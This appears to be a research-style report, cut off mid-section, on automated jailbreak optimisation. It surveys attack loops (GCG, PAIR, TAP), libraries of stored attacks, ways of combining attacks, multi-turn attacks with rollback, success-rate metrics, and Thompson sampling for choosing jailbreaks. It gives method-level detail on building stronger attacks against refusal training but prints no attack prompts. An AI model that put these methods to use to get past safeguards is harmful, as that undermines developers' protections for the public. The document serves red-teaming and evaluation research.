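# Tool-assisted jailbreak optimisation: how external tools and feedback change automated attacks on language models

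## What is a jailbreak, and how does an attack loop refine one?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error. Since 2023 researchers have increasingly automated the work. A program proposes an input, sends it to the model, scores the reply, and uses the score to propose a better input. In tool-assisted jailbreak optimisation, the program can also use resources outside the model that writes the attacks, such as a library of known attacks, a record of earlier attempts, a scoring model or a code interpreter. Developers, academics and government institutes run these attacks as red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission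 to find its weaknesses, but the same methods also work for people who don't have permission.

### Refusal training and its gaps

Developers first train language models on very large collections of internet text, including objectionable material, and add refusals afterwards. The basic method, described in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), is to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on harmful queries paired with refusals. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an instalment of the International AI Safety Report, covers two other common stages. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rated well. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks themselves and train the model to refuse them. When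 papers on jailbreaks call a model "aligned", they usually mean only that its developer trained it in some such way not to produce harmful content. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) says in a footnote that it uses the word in this narrow sense.

After training of this kind, whether the model answers or declines a request depends partly on the wording. Xue and colleagues argue that models learn to react to "refusal triggers", cues in the training queries that need not be harmful in themselves, and so also refuse innocent requests that share those cues. Models can also make the opposite error and answer a request they should decline because it is worded neutrally. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), gives two requests for the same technical details about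 igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the other, whose wording was slightly more suggestive of harm. Many jailbreaks exploit this dependence on wording by rephrasing a request without changing its content.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a new "safe-completion" method, which gives each reply a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product h × s. A clearly unsafe reply gets no reward however useful it is, while a high-level answer that leaves out the dangerous part can get a good one. Yuan and colleagues report better safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. The absence of a refusal is therefore now weak evidence that a jailbreak worked, since a model can reply politely and at length and still withhold what the attacker wanted. *Beyond Shallow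 Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. No method stopped refusals from depending on a few fragile components while also preserving general capability and keeping refusals correctable through small edits.

Prompt injection is a related attack that people often confuse with jailbreaking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intentions of the model's designer. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user, typically by hiding an instruction in an email, web page or document that the model will read on the user's behalf. Jailbreaks therefore mostly raise concerns about content that is dangerous to the public, while injections raise concerns about harms such as leaked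 private data, deleted files and unauthorised messages. But usage is loose, and the *Second Key Update* describes prompt injection as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards, which would also cover a jailbreak. The same search methods work for both attacks, so results on injections are relevant to jailbreaks, but their success rates are not interchangeable.

### Target, attacker and judge

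*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) sets out the attacker's problem. A goal describes the harmful content the attacker wants. The target model receives a prompt P and returns a reply R. It normally samples the reply from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one call and an answer on the next. A judge takes the pair (P, R) and returns 1 if the reply fulfils the goal and 0 if it does not. The attacker's task is to find a P for which the judge returns 1. In an automated attack, a second language model, the attacker model, usually writes and revises P. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases (any reply without one counts as a success), a classifier trained for the job, or a general language model with written marking instructions. All three make mistakes, and the phrase list makes the most.

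How much the attacker can see of the target decides which methods are available. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

1. White-box: the attacker has the model's weights and internal states, and can compute gradients, meaning how a small change in the input would change any quantity inside the model.
2. Black-box with output scores: the attacker cannot see inside, but gets the probabilities (or logits, the raw scores behind them) that the model gave to possible tokens.
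3. Black-box, text only: the attacker sees the final reply and nothing else.

Access to the model's output probabilities, rather than only its text, matters most while an attack is failing. Ten refusals look much alike as text, but the probabilities may show that one of the ten prompts came close to working. An attacker who sees only text needs another source for that information, and providing it is one of the main purposes of scoring tools.

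### The loop

Nasr and colleagues describe the common structure of these attacks as a four-step loop. The program first proposes one or more candidate inputs. It scores them, usually by sending them to the target and passing the replies to a judge. It then selects the candidates worth keeping and updates whatever generates the next batch, and the loop repeats.

In a hypothetical case, the attacker model writes five versions of a request, and the judge scores the target's replies 1, 1, 4, 2 and 1 out of 10. The program keeps the versions that scored 4 and 2, returns them to the attacker model with their replies and scores, and prompts it for five more. If the judge returned only "failed" for each reply, all five versions would tie and the program would have to choose arbitrarily.

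Most attacks that fit the scheme predate it, and they differ in how they carry out its steps. Nasr and colleagues sort them into four families. Gradient methods use white-box access to propose changes to individual tokens. Reinforcement-learning methods update the attacker model itself. In the team's version, this model gets five rounds per session to revise its attempt, and the program runs 32 separate sessions for each sample. The program then uses the scores to adjust the attacker model's weights. Search methods keep the weights fixed and maintain a pool of candidates. In the team's version, a "mutator" model writes a new candidate after reading selected past attempts, a critic model returns a number and a written comment, and a database keeps the promising candidates. In the fourth family, people run the loop themselves. Over 500 did so in a competition that the team organised, watching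 the target's behaviour on screen and editing their text. With these four versions, the team got past twelve published defences, mostly at success rates above 90%.

### Three loops from 2023

Three methods from 2023 established the pattern. Later papers still use them as baselines, although both the methods and the models they attacked are now dated.

Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method. It leaves the harmful request as it is and appends a suffix, 20 tokens long in the main experiments, which usually reads as gibberish. The quantity to minimise is

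L(x) = −log p(y* | x),

where x is the whole input including the suffix and y* is a short affirmative opening that restates the request. The lower L is, the more likely the model is to begin by agreeing, and a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. At each step the gradient gives a rough estimate, for every position in the suffix, of which replacement tokens would lower L most. The program draws 512 of these single-token swaps at random, computes L exactly for each, makes the best swap, and repeats this 500 times. That comes to about 256,000 evaluations of the model for one suffix.

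At each selection step, GCG tries swaps at all positions, while an earlier method, AutoPrompt, chose one position in advance and tried swaps only there. With the same number of evaluations, this difference raised the rate at which the open model Vicuna-7B produced an exact harmful string from 25% to 88%, and the rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 3% to 57%. Zou and colleagues also optimised a single suffix over 25 requests at once, and on Llama-2 it worked for 84% of 100 requests not used in the optimisation.

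GCG's score, L, is an imperfect proxy for what the attacker wants, because it measures only how the reply opens. Zou and colleagues noted that if the objective covered only the first token, the search could find a suffix that makes the model drop the request and agree to something harmless. They therefore made the target opening restate the request. When they tried suffixes on models not used in the search, success rose during the first half of the optimisation and then fell while L kept slowly improving, which they read as a sign of overfitting. Every later scorer in this literature is also an imperfect proxy in some way.

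Chao and colleagues' method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), needs only text from the target. The attacker model writes a readable prompt, the target replies, and the judge returns 0 or 1. If the score is 0, PAIR adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker model's conversation history, and the attacker tries again. The attacker must also write an assessment of how each new attempt improves on the last. The target sees each prompt without any history. In the standard setting, 30 such conversations run in parallel and each stops after at most three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries. PAIR is therefore a rather shallow loop, and some of its success may come from the 30 separate starts rather than from the refinement.

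PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini-Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but on only 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2. The headline figure of "twenty queries" is an average over successful goals only, which Chao and colleagues put at 23.7 for GPT-4. A failed goal uses all 90 queries, so the average over every goal attempted works out at about 58, still a tiny fraction of what GCG needs.

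*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR into a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of a prompt, where PAIR would write one. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work before they reach the target. It then scores the target's answers to the rest, and if none succeeds, the highest-scoring prompts start the next round. Against GPT-4, TAP had a 90% success rate with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method.

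Mehrotra and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. Without branching, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Most of the success therefore came from branching, while pruning mainly reduced the number of queries. Pruning is also an early example of a tool in this report's sense, because a call to an outside model replaces calls to the target.

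### Four kinds of attack tool

An attack tool is anything outside the attacker model that the loop can call. We can sort these tools into four kinds by what they provide to the loop.

Stored attack methods are known techniques that the loop's propose step can apply to a new goal: a template, a rewriting procedure, or a complete algorithm such as PAIR. In 2023, Zou and colleagues already had a small library of them: three optimised suffixes and a fourth that joined the three together. They tried each suffix in turn on a request until one worked. Their best single suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, while the whole set reached 86.6% and 46.9%. Different suffixes evidently worked on different requests, but the set also got more tries than any single suffix, and nearly every later comparison has the same confound.

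Memory holds the results of past attempts. PAIR's memory is its conversation history, which lasts for only one goal. The database in Nasr and colleagues' search attack lasts as long as the search. A longer-lived memory can carry results from one goal or target to another.

Scorers turn an attempt into feedback. They include the judge, TAP's pruning model, and any critic that returns a written comment as well as a score. GCG's loss serves the same purpose when the attacker has the model's weights.

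Code execution lets the attacker model write and run programs that transform text, organise a search or call the other tools in a new order. Nasr and colleagues recall that in research on fooling image classifiers, the best way to break most defences was for a person to write and run code against each one. An attacker model with an interpreter can do some of that work.

The four kinds of tool overlap slightly. A memory that keeps only successes becomes a library, and a stored method may itself be code. All four belong to the attacker and are the subject of this report. They are more clearly distinct from the target's tools, such as the functions a deployed assistant can call to search the web or query a database. Some jailbreaks exploit the target's tools. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models through Iterative Tool-Disguised Attacks via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues,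 2026) presents one example, iMIST, which works through the target's own tool-calling.

### Counting successes

To find out what a tool adds, researchers run attacks with and without it on a fixed set of harmful goals, often taken from AdvBench, HarmBench or StrongREJECT. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG, contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Many later papers use a 50-item selection without the near-duplicates. *HarmBench* (2024) is a broader framework whose first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. It uses a trained classifier as judge, which agrees with human ratings about as closely as GPT-4 does, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). StrongREJECT, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), contains questions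 that request specific harmful information. Its evaluator scores a refusal as zero and any other response by how specific and convincing it is. The HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT evaluator still did well in a comparison from September 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the common definition as the fraction of goals for which at least one of up to K replies from the target passes the judge. K is one way of stating the query budget, the number of calls to the target that an attack may make per goal.

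Some studies divide successes by attempts instead of by goals, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose an attack makes 10 attempts on each of 50 goals, and 20 of the 500 attempts succeed, or 4%. If all 20 successes fall on the same five goals, the attack has succeeded on 10% of goals. If they fall on 20 different goals, it has succeeded on 40%. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts in a public prompt-injection competition, or about 3%. The *Second Key Update* states that attackers given ten tries succeed with injections about half the time. These two figures don't contradict each other, because the first is a success rate per attempt and the second is a success rate over ten attempts.

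The budget matters because more tries mean more chances. If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Repeating an attack raises the chance of at least one success even if the attack does not improve between tries. If each try has a probability p = 0.05 of succeeding, that chance is about 40% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with p = 0.01 it reaches roughly 60% after 90 tries, which is PAIR's full budget.

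Real tries are not independent, and the formula can err in either direction. It overestimates the ASR when goals differ in difficulty. Suppose half the goals yield with probability 0.10 per try and the other half never do. The average is still 0.05, but the ASR can never exceed 50%, however many tries are made. The formula can also overestimate when tries on the same goal are similar, because whatever blocked the first is likely to block the second. It can underestimate the ASR when the loop works as intended and makes later tries better than earlier ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures that show how far real results can differ from the formula. They come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan on an Anthropic model of late 2025, and they concern injections, though the arithmetic is the same.

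| | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tries, p = 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Invented mix: p = 0.10 for half the goals, 0 for the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| Independent tries, p = 0.047 | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Measured on Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |

The measured row looks more like the invented mix than the independent case. Some attacks probably had a fair chance of success on each try while others had almost none, so the success rate after one try doesn't reliably predict the rate after a hundred.

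Repeating a request many times can produce apparent successes even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B without one. With one reply per request, none succeeded according to any of their three judges. With 100 replies per request, the stricter language-model judge counted half the requests as successes, and the judge that checks for a list of refusal phrases counted all of them. The 50% may well be too high, because some replies were incoherent or off the subject, and a judge has more chances to produce a false positive among 100 replies. Even so, when a tool raises both the ASR and the number of tries, the higher ASR alone doesn't show that the tool does more than add tries.

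Changing how many replies each attack may draw from the target can reverse their ranking. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues found that an iterative rewriting attack beat DeepInception, a fixed template that wraps the request in fiction, by 32 percentage points when rewriting could draw up to 25 replies per goal and DeepInception one. With at most five replies each, DeepInception led by 50 points. The change also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole swing. Attacks allowed the same number of replies can also differ in total effort, because that count leaves out work such as TAP's evaluator calls and GCG's gradient computations, which take time and money.

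## What does a library of existing attacks add to the loop?

*JailbreakOPT* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between two kinds of single-message attack. A hand-written jailbreak can be elaborate, with a whole scenario or an unusual format, but its wording stays the same however the target responds. Iterative methods adapt to the target's replies, but often through small changes (GCG swaps one token per step), so they can use many queries on variations of a prompt that had little chance of working.

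Shi and colleagues give the loop larger pieces to work with by supplying a library of single attack prompts, which they call "atomic". For each goal, the loop selects attacks from the library and combines them into one self-contained prompt. It carries results over to later goals through Thompson sampling, a statistical rule for choosing among options whose success rates are uncertain. Across several target models, the team reports a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the atomic attacks or existing iterative methods, and fewer attacks until the first success. The second measure, like PAIR's "twenty queries", can look good if it leaves out the goals on which an attack never succeeds.

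In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a stored attack and a repeated search separately and then together. Their main target was the open model Llama-3.1-8B, with a defence that makes the model assess each request before answering it. One stored attack, sent once, succeeded 4.7% of the time. A search that sent up to 100 superficial variations of the plain request succeeded on 3% of goals. Sending the stored attack up to 100 times succeeded on 67% of goals.

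Much of the jump from 4.7% to 67% comes from repeated attempts. A fairer comparison gives both methods 100 queries. On that budget, switching from superficial variations to the stored attack raised success from 3% to 67%. The same switch raised success from zero to 22% and 15% on two other small models. The 67% falls to 24% if only replies with practically useful detail count.

### Why a combination can beat its parts, and why it can fail

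*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early explanation of why attacks might combine well. It proposed that refusal training fails in two ways. With "competing objectives", the model's training to follow instructions and continue text fluently conflicts with its training to refuse. With "mismatched generalization", the model can understand a kind of input that its much narrower refusal training never covered. An attack that exploits only one of these weaknesses could therefore be combined with one that exploits the other.

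*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested attacks on 32 requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, with the replies labelled by hand. Against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, three simple techniques succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 of the requests, so together they covered at most 17. A prompt combining all three succeeded on 21, including at least four requests on which none of the techniques worked alone. Two larger combinations succeeded on 84% and 81% of requests against Claude, and 69% and 94% against GPT-4, so adding techniques usually helped but not always. A plain list of attacks was also effective. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model, although an attacker might need 28 tries to find it.

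Two tools that rarely succeed alone can succeed often when combined. Suppose a target refuses any request that fails either of two independent checks, one on its subject and one on its apparent purpose, and that an unaltered request passes each check 5% of the time. Tool A raises the pass rate on the first check to 80% and doesn't affect the second. Tool B raises the pass rate on the second to 80% and doesn't affect the first. Each tool alone gets 4% of requests past both checks, and the two together get 64% past. However, each alteration risks obscuring the original request, which the final prompt must still convey.

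| | Passes both checks | Request still intact | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A alone | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| Tool B alone | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| A and B, compatible | 64% | 90% | 58% |
| A and B, garbled | 64% | 10% | 6% |

The prompt can be garbled before it reaches the target. If A changes the format of the text and B is a language model that rewrites ordinary prose, B may undo A's change or misinterpret the text. Applying B first may avoid this. Another solution is to merge the tools. *RedDarwin* (2026) combines two attacks by reorganising their parts into one procedure, rather than running one after the other.

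A prompt can also fail because the target can't understand it, even if it arrives intact. Wei and colleagues found that one technique succeeded on 34% of requests against GPT-4 but only 3% against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 91% of cases, the weaker model neither refused nor answered the request, and the team's combined attacks failed on it for the same reason. A library that works well against a capable target may therefore do badly against a less capable one.

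### Attacks as small programs

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) treats combining attacks as a search problem. It defines a small programming language in which each building block takes a text and returns an altered text, so any block can follow any other. The search starts from a pool of 22 known attacks written in this language. In each round, an auxiliary language model reads 15 programs from the pool and writes 20 new ones. The system tries each valid program on five harmful requests and adds those that score above the pool's average to the pool.

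Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 20 best programs averaged over 80% success by the tenth round. The team then repeated the search with only two generic building blocks, removing the specialised ones that people had designed. The average was still below 70% after 80 rounds. One of the generic blocks can run arbitrary code, so the restricted language could still express the same attacks. The specialised blocks evidently helped by making good attacks easier to find, and a library probably helps a loop in the same way.

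Programs with more blocks also succeeded more often on average. This is weaker evidence that combining blocks helps, because the search may have added blocks mainly to programs that already worked.

In a final test on 50 requests, the best new program beat the best starting attack on all six target models, by margins ranging from 10 percentage points on GPT-3.5 to 50 on GPT-4o. These figures are rough, since the judge agreed with human labels on only 78% of a sample of replies. The two Claude models also had extra protection in this test, because Anthropic had noticed the harmful output and added filters to the team's account. Success often depended on the target. For example, the ten best programs against Llama-3-70B did not transfer even to the smaller Llama-3-8B.

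### How often do combinations work?

A search keeps only its successes, so its best results are a poor guide to how a typical combination performs. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of twelve simple attacks, without any search, on 520 AdvBench requests. The second attack in each pair rewrote the output of the first. The targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. A pair passed if both alterations were still recognisable in the final prompt and its ASR was higher than that of either attack alone.

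Only 5% to 14% of pairs passed, depending on the target, and no pair beat both its parts on all three models. Attacks that change the format of the text often ruined the combination when they came first, while attacks that change the argument or tone coexisted better. Preserving both alterations did not guarantee success. One group of combinations preserved both in an average of 338 of the 520 prompts but succeeded on only 0.76% of those.

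One of the twelve attacks was much stronger than the others, with an ASR between 47% and 70% on its own. When it was placed second in a pair with a weak attack, the pair often did better than the weak attack alone but worse than the strong one alone, so adding the weak attack lowered the success rate. A study that compared each pair only with its weaker attack would have counted these pairs as successful combinations.

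The 5% to 14% range is approximate. Any improvement counted, however small, and Bugnot and colleagues compared each pair's ASR on the prompts that kept both alterations with each part's ASR on all 520. The targets were also old, and the team chose them partly because stronger safeguards might have blocked the weak attacks uniformly. A loop with feedback can tolerate a low share of good pairs because it can drop the bad ones, but it has to find the good ones first. A library of twelve tools offers 132 ordered pairs, of which only about 7 to 18 would be worth using, and these differ between targets.

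### A library that adds new attacks

Attacks go out of date as developers train against them, so a fixed library becomes less useful. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automates the addition of new attacks. One agent, a language model that plans and acts through software, searches a database of research papers for recent work on jailbreaks. It rates each paper for novelty and reported success, then writes code for the methods that need only black-box access. It also proposes new attacks that combine ideas from the papers. Each new attack is tested on part of HarmBench, and if it succeeds on fewer than 30% of requests, the agent revises the code. Attacks that pass enter the library with a common interface, so a second agent can select and combine them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses a similar interface to make published attacks runnable as small modules.

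The library began with four attacks that people had devised, and the agent added eight. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the system's success rate was 75% with only the human attacks, 78% with only the agent's attacks and 82% with both. Adding the agent's attacks to the human ones thus brought a modest gain of seven points, which would amount to about 17 of the 240 HarmBench requests in the main test. The more striking result may be that the agent's attacks did about as well on their own as the human attacks did.

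Combining attacks had a larger effect. Zhou and colleagues took the ten most successful combinations from the system's memory and tested each on its own. The best, a pair, reached 83%, compared with 63% for the best single attack. It also did slightly better than the full system, which chose its tools afresh for each request and reached 82%. On this model, an attacker who already knew which pair to use would have done as well without the full system. The pair's result may be slightly inflated, because the team chose it after a run on the same benchmark.

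The library's benefit was clearest against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 28% of requests and four other automated methods succeeded on at most 5%. The best fixed attack, a single hand-written prompt, succeeded on 14%, half AutoRedTeamer's rate. Against GPT-4o, a rival method, AutoDAN-Turbo, did better than AutoRedTeamer, with 76% to 69%.

AutoRedTeamer also made fewer model calls per request than PAIR on Llama-3.1-70B (14 compared with 26), not counting the 82 calls it used to build its library. But it took longer, at 1.1 minutes per request compared with 0.4 for PAIR.

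A library of attacks is of little use without a sensible way to choose among them. When the team made the system select attacks at random from the same library, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 69% to 12%. PAIR, one of the tools in that library, reached 53% on its own. Random selection could be expected to do badly, given how scarce good pairs were in Bugnot and colleagues' test.

Zhou and colleagues also added a relevance check to guard against garbling. It compares each altered request with the original purpose, and if the two differ too much, the system writes a replacement. Without such a check, a loop can raise its score by drifting towards a milder request that the target will answer.

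### Whole attacks as services

The tools described so far mostly alter a single message. Other attacks run over a whole conversation, and these are harder to put in a library because each has its own rules for when to continue, retry or start again. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) packaged three of them as services that an "auditor" model can call. Crescendo escalates gradually from harmless questions, ActorAttack organises the conversation around a series of roles, and X-Teaming uses several models to plan the attack and revise its messages. The service proposes the next message or scores the last reply. The auditor decides whether to send the message, and can roll the conversation back to delete a failed attempt from the history the target receives.

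Dou and Yang tested this arrangement on 200 HarmBench behaviours, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the auditor and Llama-3.1-8B as the target. Each conversation could last seven turns, with up to three retries per turn. X-Teaming's original code succeeded on 65% of the behaviours, and the AJAR version on 76%. AJAR alone succeeded on 47 behaviours, and the original alone on 25. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives a p-value of about 0.01 on those counts. This is weaker evidence than the p < 0.001 they report, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. For Crescendo, AJAR succeeded on 91% of the behaviours and PyRIT, an existing red-teaming toolkit, on 87.5%. AJAR alone succeeded on 22 behaviours and PyRIT alone on 15, a difference that could easily be chance.

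X-Teaming's improvement does not show that a library helps, because the auditor ran one attack at a time rather than combining them. Dou and Yang attribute the improvement mainly to rollback, which occurred before success in 36 of the 47 newly successful cases. In the original version, the target's earlier refusals stayed in the conversation and seemed to make later refusals more likely. This explanation is plausible, but Dou and Yang did not run AJAR with rollback switched off. Rollback also assumes that the attacker can edit the conversation history, which Wei and colleagues had ruled out in their tests.

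*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that parts of conversational attacks combine well. The study split five such attacks into interchangeable components, such as the part that writes messages and the part that decides when to retry. A new attack assembled from the strongest components of Crescendo and X-Teaming outperformed both on 19 of 21 target models. The study also found that sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could rival methods that generate many different strategies, provided that the message writer and the retry rules were good. Some of the apparent benefit of variety in a large library may therefore come from making more attempts.

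In another experiment, Dou and Yang changed the setting by giving the target simulated tools that it could call during the conversation.

| | Text only | Target has tools | Behaviours gained | Behaviours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 51% | 56% | 42 | 32 |
| Crescendo | 91% | 78% | 11 | 37 |
| X-Teaming | 76% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

The two falls are far too large to be chance, but ActorAttack's rise could well be. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the slow build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on, whereas ActorAttack does more of its planning at the start. Crescendo had a different scoring prompt, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. ActorAttack and X-Teaming had nearly the same scoring prompt, and X-Teaming's 25-point lead over ActorAttack disappeared once the target had tools. An attacker who chose X-Teaming for its text-only results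 would no longer have had a reason to prefer it.

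## How does the attacker choose which tool to try next?

Testing every tool in a large library on every goal takes too many queries. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) estimates that testing about 100 known jailbreaks on 1,000 requests would take roughly 100,000 queries. Choosing at random takes fewer queries but can work very badly, as it did for AutoRedTeamer. An attacker therefore needs a rule that uses the results so far to pick the next tool.

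Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with different, unknown chances of paying out, and can learn about each one only by playing it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest version, in which there are K actions, action k succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability θₖ, and the aim is to get as many successes as possible over a long series of tries. For an attacker, the actions are tools, each try uses at least one query, and the judge determines whether the try succeeded.

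An attacker that always uses the tool with the best record so far, known as the "greedy" rule, can get stuck on a worse tool. Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, where untried actions are assumed to succeed 50% of the time. If the 70% action succeeds on its first two tries, its estimated rate rises above 50%, and with more tries it settles near 70%. The greedy rule then never selects the two better actions. Adding occasional random tries solves this problem, but tools that have failed hundreds of times get as many of these tries as tools with hardly any record.

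### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and which JailbreakOPT also uses, makes the amount of exploration depend on how uncertain each tool's success rate is. For each tool, the program keeps a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate θ is:

p(θ) ∝ θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The mean is α/(α + β), and the distribution gets narrower as α + β grows. The procedure has four steps:

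1. Start every tool at Beta(1,1), which treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.
2. Draw one random value from each tool's distribution.
3. Use the tool with the highest draw.
4. Add 1 to that tool's α if it succeeded, or to its β if it failed, and return to step 2.

Suppose tool A has worked on three of its four tries, tool B has worked on its only try, and tool C is untried. Their distributions are Beta(4,2), Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,1). A and B have the same mean, 2/3, but one try is weaker evidence than four, so B's distribution is wider and produces very high draws more often. The program is therefore more likely to choose B than A next, although A has more successes.

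| Tool | Record | Distribution | Mean | Chance of being next | Chance after B fails once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | Beta(4,2) | 0.67 | 36% | 52% |
| B | 1 of 1 | Beta(2,1) | 0.67 | 43% | 20% |
| C | untried | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 21% | 28% |

One failure more than halves B's share, because B had so little evidence behind it. A similar failure would move A's share less.

Thompson sampling also stops wasting tries on tools that are almost certainly worse than another. In another example from Russo and colleagues, one action has succeeded in 60% of a thousand tries, a second has succeeded in 40% of a thousand tries, and a third has an estimated success rate of 40% from only a handful of tries. Thompson sampling picks them about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time, respectively. It picks the third more often than the second because only the third still has a realistic chance of being the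 best.

### Choosing among 70 jailbreaks

Shukla and colleagues tested several bandit rules for choosing among 70 known jailbreaks, targeting 15 open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters. They trained each rule on 9,036 harmful requests, using one jailbreak per request, and then measured its success on 1,239 others. Thompson sampling did about 37 percentage points better than choosing jailbreaks at random.

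The study's headline figure, an average success rate of 97%, comes from a version that tries five jailbreaks on each request and counts the request as a success if any of them works. The requests were also fairly easy. The target models answered 44% of them without any jailbreak, and the jailbreak that worked best on average raised this to 73%.

Much of the benefit came from choosing jailbreaks that suited the target. A jailbreak that did very well on other models succeeded only 6% of the time against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, while Thompson sampling found better options and reached 49%. But a rule that settles on a fixed mix of jailbreaks cannot be expected to beat the best single jailbreak for that target, because its expected success rate is a weighted average of the rates in the mix.

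Learning also took many tries. When Shukla and colleagues removed the learning phase, so the rules had to learn during the test, success dropped considerably for every rule that receives only the result of the jailbreak it chose. The test allowed about 18 tries per jailbreak, compared with about 129 in the learning phase.

A simpler plan would use the learning phase to test all 70 jailbreaks on the same 129 requests and keep the one that works most often. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests can make this plan select a poor jailbreak. They found an order for which the selected jailbreak worked only 5% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67%. But they searched for that order, and an attacker can shuffle the requests. A success rate measured on 129 randomly chosen requests is usually within nine percentage points of the true rate, so the simpler plan might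 do nearly as well as Thompson sampling.

### What a regret guarantee promises

Researchers judge bandit rules by their regret, the number of successes lost by comparison with always using the single best tool. For K tools and T tries, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on Thompson sampling's expected regret that is proportional to

√(K T ln T).

This is the total loss over all T tries. Dividing it by T gives the average loss per try, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. Shukla and colleagues are referring to this average when they write that the gap to the best jailbreak vanishes.

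The guarantee is weak for short runs. With 70 jailbreaks and 9,036 tries, the bound on average regret is 0.27, or 27 percentage points, multiplied by an unspecified constant. With 50 tries, the 0.27 rises to more than 2, which is uninformative because a success rate cannot fall by more than 1. These are worst-case figures, and in practice Thompson sampling had almost no regret by the end of a run against Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker with a few dozen goals would have to rely on experimental results like that one, because the theorem gives no useful bound at that scale.

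Low regret also means only that the rule did about as well as always using the best single tool. A rule can have no regret and still fail on most goals if every tool in the library is poor. If different tools work on different goals, switching between them could do much better than using any one of them. Shukla and colleagues note that, in general, no rule is guaranteed to approach the best possible sequence of choices.

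The Thompson sampling bound also assumes that each tool's success rate stays fixed. EXP3, another rule in the study, has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of results, even one chosen to mislead it. It explores more to achieve this. In a test where the learning requests came from different subject areas than the final ones, EXP3 averaged 73% and Thompson sampling averaged 85%.

### Taking the situation into account

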